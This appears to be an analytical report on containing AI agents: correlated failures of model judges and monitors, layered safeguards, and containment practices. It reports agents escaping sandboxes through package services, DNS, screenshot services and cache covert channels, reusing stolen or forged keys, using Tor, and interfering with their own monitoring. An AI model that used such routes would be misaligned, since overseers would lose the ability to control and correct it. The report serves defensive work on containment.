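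Models bought from two companies may still make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Shared training data is a plausible cause of such overlap, but developers publish too little about their data for outsiders to test this well.

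AI models' mistakes may be growing more alike as the models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply by being right. *Hidden Clones* (2026) also found overlap among models that handle both images and text. Across 136 pairs of models, the average correlation in which questions they got right was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

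Hard questions explain some of this overlap, as they did for Knight and Leveson's student programmers, but not all of it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This suggests a shared misconception, because models that merely found a question hard would spread their guesses more widely.

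These studies mostly used multiple-choice tests, so models that write code or supervise agents may make the same errors more or less often than the results suggest. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) aims to test whether programs written by different coding agents fail together, and notes that using several versions could still help even if their failures were linked.

### Using one model to check another

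Many developers use a language model as a "judge" of another model's work, and some use a panel of judges that votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent.

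If the same rate applied when one of these models checked another's work, the checker would miss nearly two-thirds of the mistakes. A developer who relied on the checker's overall accuracy would expect it to miss about one in twelve.

Adding more judges has a limited effect. Statisticians estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides with the formula

**effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

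where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. However many similar judges joined, the total could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The beta-factor model has a similar ceiling of 1/β for identical backups.

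All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave a unanimous answer on 319 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Some questions were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a few of these errors may be debatable. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only about 2.7 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

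Voting can also lose correct answers that some models in a panel gave. On the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) shows that a better way of combining answers cannot fully solve this problem. In the paper's mathematical model, the error rate approaches a floor above zero as the panel grows. If each model is right 90% of the time and the hidden factors behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even a panel of unlimited size would be wrong about 3.5% of the time.

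Judges can also be biased towards models like themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of others and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

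*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having a model from another family check a model's work was often more useful than having the model check its own work or using a checker from the same family. Checking also helped more on mathematics and logic problems, where it may be easier to spot a faulty step than to find the solution.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors differed even more between leading models and smaller ones that anyone can download, with a correlation of only 0.07. But a checker that makes different errors is useful only if it is also accurate, and the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. A developer that stopped an agent whenever a small model objected would stop a great deal of harmless work. On the main test, a mixed panel of eleven judges was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a test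 about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68%.

### When a weaker but different safeguard is better

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and a monitoring model misses 80 of them (8%). The developer can add one more safeguard.

The first option is a second model from another company, which also misses 8% of harmful actions on its own. If we apply the 64% from Hossain and colleagues, it misses 51 of the 80 actions that the first model missed. The second option is a network rule that blocks connections to all but a short list of approved addresses. On its own, this rule is much weaker, because 30% of the harmful actions use approved addresses or no connection at all. But it does not depend on anyone recognising that an action is harmful. If its misses are unrelated to the first model's, it misses only 24 of the 80.

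| Second safeguard | Share missed when it works alone | Share missed of the 80 | Harmful actions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 |
| Similar model, failing independently | 8% | 8% | 6 |
| Similar model, with linked failures | 8% | 64% | 51 |
| Network rule, failing independently | 30% | 30% | 24 |
| Network rule, with linked failures | 30% | 80% | 64 |

The better choice is the safeguard that misses fewer of the 80 harmful actions the first model misses. Its performance on the other 920 does not matter, because the first model already stops those. If the network rule fails independently, it is better than the linked model as long as it misses less than 64% of harmful actions overall. If both candidates fail independently, the second model is much better. This agrees with a theorem by Turkmen and colleagues, who show that picking the most accurate models is best when errors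 are independent.

The last row shows that safeguards of different kinds can still fail together. The network rule lets through traffic to an approved address, and a monitor may be especially likely to overlook that traffic because it looks like ordinary work. OpenAI's agents escaped by this kind of route when they used the approved package service.

The network rule also blocks legitimate work that needs an unlisted address, which the table leaves out. The 64% comes from judges comparing pairs of answers, so a developer would need to measure the figure for its own monitors. It could do this by collecting harmful actions that the first monitor missed and testing each candidate safeguard on them.

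### An adversary that looks for the gaps

Critics on AI safety forums object that such calculations mean little against an intelligent adversary. A correlation measured on a fixed set of questions describes accidental failures, where nobody picks the inputs to cause a failure. A capable AI system could look for an action that defeats every safeguard, or cause unrelated safeguards to fail at once. In the example above, an agent that learned which addresses were approved could use only those, and the network rule would not stop it. Some critics conclude that one very secure barrier is better than several weak ones, because a strong enough attacker will get through them all.

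The objection is right that multiplying failure rates overstates the protection against any attacker that can keep its progress. The same input might fool two models even if their ordinary mistakes have a low correlation. A high correlation is still a useful warning, because an adversary may not have to search hard for a weakness that the models already share.

The case for preferring one very secure barrier is weaker, because nobody has a practical way to show that complex software is secure. If the barrier's designers had missed a flaw, there would be no other safeguard to prevent a failure.

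Safeguards of different kinds also increase the number of separate things that must go wrong. Suppose an agent wants to copy a large secret file out of a company. A model checks its commands, a network rule limits where it can send data, a person must approve large transfers, and the network hardware limits how much it can send per hour. The agent may find wording that fools the model, and the same wording might fool a second model, but it would not change the hardware limit. To send the whole file quickly, the agent has to deceive the model and the person, find a permitted route and get around the hardware limit. These tasks need different skills and access, and each attempt gives staff another chance to notice.

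AISI's test gives this reply some support, because a human maintainer refused to approve an agent's malicious code. But one refusal does not show that people are reliable, and a person who sees only a summary written by the agent is barely a separate check. An agent could also get around the hardware limit by sending the file slowly.

Different kinds of safeguard can still share a weakness, such as one administrator account that controls them all. A developer can check for this by counting, for each account, service and supplier, how many safeguards would fail if an attacker controlled it.

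The protection that different safeguards provide also depends on the agent's skills. They can stop an agent that has only some of the skills needed to defeat them all, but may only delay one that has every skill needed. Nobody has measured where current models fall in that range.

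## Which containment practices carry over to AI agents?

If developers cannot rely on an AI agent to behave, or on a monitor to detect when it doesn't, they have to limit what the agent can reach. Most of the practices that laboratories and computer security engineers use for this carry over to AI agents, but several need changes because they were designed for hazards that do not try to escape.

### How an agent differs from a pathogen

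An agent can plan, keep notes and combine several small weaknesses into an escape route, whereas a spore drifts through a crack by chance. A developer can also start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes, all with the same skills, without the host and time that a virus needs to multiply.

Agents can act faster than staff can respond. A laboratory infection usually takes days to cause symptoms and longer to become an outbreak, so investigators have some time to trace contacts, whereas an agent can use a stolen password within seconds.

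The fourth difference is that an agent is useful only if its work, such as code or messages, leaves the sandbox. Researchers can learn about a virus without letting it leave the room, and can sterilise other material in an autoclave before it leaves. No machine can remove the harmful part of a program and leave the rest intact, so somebody has to judge whether the output is safe to release.

Agents are easier to contain in other ways. A developer can record every command, pause an agent, repeat the same situation and switch off the computers that run the model, whereas nobody can switch off an escaped virus. But switching off those computers does not stop any copy of the model that an agent has made on a computer outside the developer's control, or remove the passwords or malicious code that agents have left elsewhere.

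| Practice | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | With changes | The level has to depend on the agent's tools and access, and models change quickly |
| Double barriers | With changes | One flaw can open two identical barriers |
| Default-closed networks | Yes | They block routes that nobody has thought of |
| No shared services | Only partly | Agents on one machine share at least its processor |
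| Short-lived credentials | Yes | A stolen password soon stops working |
| Checks before a run | Yes | They are cheap and find connections left open by mistake |
| Tripwires | With changes | An agent may recognise the bait |
| Tested shutdown | With changes | It has to be fast and reach every copy |
| Recovery from clean copies | Partly | It restores data but cannot recall a leak |
| Sterilising everything that leaves | No | It would destroy the useful output |

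### Graded levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In 2023 Anthropic adapted the biosafety levels into the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 covers systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or have some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

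Biosafety levels mainly keep microbes from escaping, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard mainly guards against people, with security measures that make the model harder to steal and deployment measures that make it harder to misuse. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model, which could slow both a human thief and a model trying to copy itself out. If the model were a one-terabyte file and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than 11 days.

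Anthropic changed the policy considerably in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to a less careful one, which is a reasonable argument for the change. But a safety level gives much less protection if it no longer stops the work. In biosafety, a laboratory without a Level 4 suite is not supposed to grow a Level 4 virus, whatever its rivals are doing.

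Grading would help more with agents if it considered the work as well as the hazard, as the biosafety manual does. An agent with open internet access and no filters needs stronger containment than the same model answering questions without tools. Government guidance has moved in this direction. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. This general guidance on agents advises organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

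However, the subject of a task is a poor guide to its risk. One of the OpenAI agents that tried to break into the package service in May 2026 only had to fill in a spreadsheet. Its tools and the obstacle it faced contributed more to the risk than the subject of its task did.

Containment levels for AI also go out of date quickly, because a developer has to reconsider its containment with each new model, whereas a microbe can stay at the same biosafety level for decades. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and gave agents the goal of taking control of its research section. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

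### Double barriers

A Level 4 laboratory can put two identical filters in a row because particles do not learn how to get through them. Putting an agent's sandbox inside a second, identical one would add much less protection, because the agent could probably escape both through the same flaw.

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face breach uses different kinds of barriers. High-risk code from a model must run inside a virtual machine. Two sets of network controls limit what the virtual machine can contact, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of servers. OpenAI also says it has added controls to stop a program, or a service an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

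OpenAI later ordered its own agents to attack these defences. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that some escaped from their virtual machines by combining several bugs. This is good evidence for a second layer, because an agent that escapes its virtual machine should still be subject to the cluster's network controls. OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of the software, including the Linux kernel, which many other organisations also use.

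Different barriers can still depend on the same settings. On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan, an agent in a training run got online through a misconfigured DNS server and reached an outside chatbot. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and most networks allow it because little works without it.

### Default-closed networks and shared services

Keeping a network closed by default blocks every connection that nobody has approved, including routes its designers never considered. This makes it one of the most useful practices against an agent that searches for gaps.

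An approved connection can carry more than its owner intended, though. In July, one of OpenAI's agents packed a small program into a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The program fetched information from other sites and displayed it on the page, and the agent read it from the screenshot. A filter that searched text for stolen passwords could easily have missed them in an image.

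OpenAI has since gone further by restarting frontier training on 1 October without live internet access. Agents now use an "offline world" of stored web pages (Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Some connections remain for measurement, logging and checking identities. OpenAI's attacking agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). The company says it has patched the software and tightened the restrictions.

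A full air gap would remove those connections too, but would be expensive. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said research teams would have to work at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security would be worth the cost. He was discussing whole data centres, and isolating a small group of machines for the most dangerous tests should cost much less.

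Removing shared services is harder than closing the network. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, it restricted the requests agents could make. Agents that had exchanged messages in files began creating folders with the messages as their names. In the later tests, agents on separate virtual machines communicated through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, by changing its contents and timing how long data took to load. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973.

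Putting every agent on its own physical machine would close the cache channel, but a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents is unlikely to do that. OpenAI instead added checks to detect agents trying to collaborate. Separate machines are probably worth paying for in the riskiest tests.

### Coding with package downloads

Suppose that a developer wants to test whether an agent can build a small web application. Programmers rarely write everything from scratch, so the agent needs packages of ready-made code. The developer can supply them in four ways:

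| Arrangement | What the agent can use | Main route out |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Any package and current instructions | Any website |
| Internal service that fetches packages on request | Almost any package | The service's own connection |
| Frozen, read-only copy of selected packages | Whatever staff copied in advance | A flaw in the sandbox itself |
| No packages | Only what comes with the programming language | A flaw in the sandbox itself |

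Before July, OpenAI used the second arrangement for some of its training and tests, and agents turned the service's connection into a way out. A frozen copy needs no connection while the agent is running. Its cost is that some packages will be missing. Suppose that an application needs 20 packages, and that the copy contains each of them with a probability of 99%. The agent finds all 20 with a probability of

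**0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82**

so about 18% of tasks lack at least one package. In 100,000 runs, that means about 18,000 blocked tasks. Some agents will find a substitute, but others will face the kind of obstacle that led agents to probe their surroundings in 2026. In the risk formula, stronger isolation makes the barrier less likely to fail but also makes initiating events more common. Raising the coverage to 99.9% would reduce the share of blocked tasks to about 2%.

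The developer can also let the agent report a missing package and end the task without losing marks. Staff review these reports and add suitable packages to the next day's copy, using a computer that the agent cannot reach. A request then takes a day instead of a second. That delay is acceptable in a test and usually in training, but may not be for a customer who wants a working application the same day.

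Isolation suits training and testing better than everyday work, partly because finished code has to leave the sandbox before anyone can use it. In a test, the developer can run the code in another sealed environment, record the score and delete the code. A customer will run it on a real computer, perhaps with access to real data, so it needs a review first. OpenAI says that live internet access is unnecessary for training and most tests, but it sells agents that browse the web.

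### Short-lived credentials

Short-lived credentials are passwords or digital keys that stop working within minutes or hours. Giving them to an agent makes a stolen credential less useful to the thief, just as a visitor's pass at the chlorine works is less useful to a thief if it expires at the end of the day.

OpenAI's agents took advantage of credentials that lasted too long. On 9 July, OpenAI's package service issued access keys that were valid for a year to agents that had not logged in. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The keys' owners had presumably forgotten them. If the keys had expired after an hour, they would almost certainly have been useless by the time the agent found them.

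Short-lived credentials need a system that issues new ones, and that system becomes a target. In June, agents sent the package service a forged administrator key with an invalid signature, and the renewal process returned a valid key because of a flaw. A shorter lifetime would not have helped, because the agents could have obtained another key the same way. Short-lived credentials carry over well to AI agents, but only if the agent cannot reach the system that issues keys and that system gives each key very limited permissions.

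### Checking the isolation before a run

High-containment laboratories check that air is flowing the right way before anyone starts work. Similarly, before an AI test begins, a short program should run inside the sandbox and try to get out. Besides trying to reach an ordinary website, it should try DNS and approved services, which agents have also used to get out. The test should start only if every attempt fails.

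Reviewing a containment design is not enough. A specialist security company helped AISI build the simulated network that Astra later defeated, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. A misconfigured router still let agents outside the network appear to be inside it, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap in containment, so one check at the start is not enough. The company is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. In July 2026, AISI similarly tried using AI models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform.

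If an attacking agent fails to find a way out, that is only weak evidence that the next model will fail too. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on its tests, but acknowledges that more capable models may find weaknesses that its attacking agents missed.

### Tripwires, and isolation without detection

A tripwire in computer security is something no legitimate user needs, such as a file of fake passwords. Anyone who uses one of the passwords sets off an alert. Tripwires cause few false alarms and can detect intruders who use new methods. OpenAI says it is adding them to its research systems.

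Unlike a microbe, an agent may notice that something is bait. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and trying to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much may also learn to recognize passwords planted as bait. Developers should therefore change their tripwires and combine them with monitoring that does not depend on deception.

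AISI's own incident in July was discovered partly because an agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. This triggered the first security alert (Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*), so an agent that acted less conspicuously might have gone unnoticed for longer.

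Some researchers think developers have focused too much on strengthening the barriers around AI agents. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), written by Ritika Verma for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that people must be able to see a problem to contain it, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

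AISI's simulated network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, so a team would have had time to act. If a team had a 10% chance of noticing the attack each hour, it would miss the slower attack about 1% of the time (0.9^42.6) and the faster one about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4). Monitoring that is good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if the successor is no better at hiding.

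AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, so the test does not show that either model could successfully attack a defended company. The NCSC also cautioned against concluding from the result that a model could evade a capable security team.

Verma is right that isolation is inadequate without detection, because an undetected agent can keep searching until it finds a gap. Isolation is still necessary, because an agent with open internet access can do harm before anyone reads the alert. Someone must also act on the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert and an accurate explanation of it but let the test continue.

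### Shutdown

OpenAI has since changed the default response to an alert. Its monitors examine agents' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts go to staff on call at any hour, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

This makes the procedure closer to fail-safe, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent can keep acting for an hour after the monitor first flags it. Stopping it within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to gain control of groups of servers, but far too slow for NotPetya, which spread through Maersk in seven minutes. For the fastest attacks, software has to stop the agent first and let people decide whether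 to restart it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had already studied the incident in detail when it made this claim.

Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has handed to others. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which the operator of a military logistics system suspends an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The article proposes that defence organisations show under stress that they can withdraw authority from every delegated process, confirm the withdrawal from independent records and continue essential work without the AI.

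A developer could test the first two by starting a group of harmless agents that delegate tasks to one another, ordering a shutdown and counting how many are still active a minute later. The third is harder outside a laboratory. A cybersecurity test can stop at any time without hurting anyone, but a hospital that relies on an agent to order medicines needs people who can take over when the agent is shut down.

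### Recovery

Offline backups protect against an agent that deletes files, just as they protect against other attackers. Cleaning up afterwards is harder because an agent may have created accounts or hidden keys that let other agents back in. Rebuilding a system from a clean copy is safer than removing whatever staff find, although the copy may still contain the original flaw.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. It then restored a more restricted way to run code, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Restoring access in stages gives staff a chance to catch a mistake before it affects everything.

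Recovery may also have to include the model. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Training rewarded some of this behaviour, so rebuilding the service could not remove what the model had learned.

### Measures in place and measures promised

The organisations involved had put some of these practices into effect by December 2026, but others were still plans or advice.

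| Organisation | Reported as in place | In development, promised or advised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code, two network layers, the 30-minute rule, frontier training without live internet | A tool to stop all tests of one type, automatic shutdown if staff do not respond, continuous attacks by its own agents |
| AISI | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, redesigned tests | Later phases of its security work |
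| Australian Signals Directorate | Published guidance | Advice that organisations still have to carry out |
| UK government | AISI's testing of advanced models | New ways to contain incidents, changes to a cybersecurity bill |

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its July incident. By 1 October it had completed the first phase of changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Live monitoring addresses the most obvious weakness in July, which was that nobody was watching the test itself.

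The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, is for organisations that test agents with access to code, tools, credentials or networks. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, giving it few permissions and short-lived credentials, and testing emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The advice is sound and addresses what failed during the summer, but it does not cover agents in everyday use.

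That gap matters because agents have caused problems there too. The two OpenAI agents that interfered with their own monitoring in October were doing internal coding work. That month, Anthropic also disclosed unintended actions by Claude, some during ordinary use, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

British ministers have promised broader measures. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said government bodies would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving agents (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Planned changes to a cybersecurity bill would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Many details were still undecided.

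OpenAI and AISI are also the main sources for the measures they have put in place. The DNS failure in September happened after OpenAI had announced stricter network isolation, which shows why an outside check would be useful.

### Is perfect containment impossible?

Some computer scientists argue that no containment method can be perfect. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) bases this argument on computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person.

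Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker. It takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether running them would harm people. Now choose any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It simulates T running on I, which harms nobody.
2. If the simulation finishes, it does something harmful.

The new program causes harm only if T eventually finishes, so the perfect checker could determine whether T finishes by checking the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program T and input I. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that perfect containment is also impossible, because it would require such a checker.

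The proof is valid, but it has limited practical importance. It rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but not a proof that a particular program is safe. The seL4 proof, for example, established certain properties of one kernel. The argument is also not specific to AI. It applies equally to payroll software, which companies use anyway.

A checker can also avoid approving harmful programs by rejecting every program it cannot verify as safe. It will then block some harmless programs, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. The proof does not establish how many harmless programs it would have to block.

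Most of the practices that carry over to agents work without anyone having to predict harm. For example, cutting the power after an hour stops the agent whatever it was going to do next, and unplugging a cable stops all data passing through it, harmful or not.

The argument applies more directly to the output that people let out of containment. Nobody can write a program that correctly judges every piece of code an agent might produce, but developers can reduce the problem by accepting less output. For example, a cybersecurity test may need only a pass or fail from each run, so staff can keep everything else sealed. A coding agent's output can't be restricted this much, because the agent has to hand over its code.
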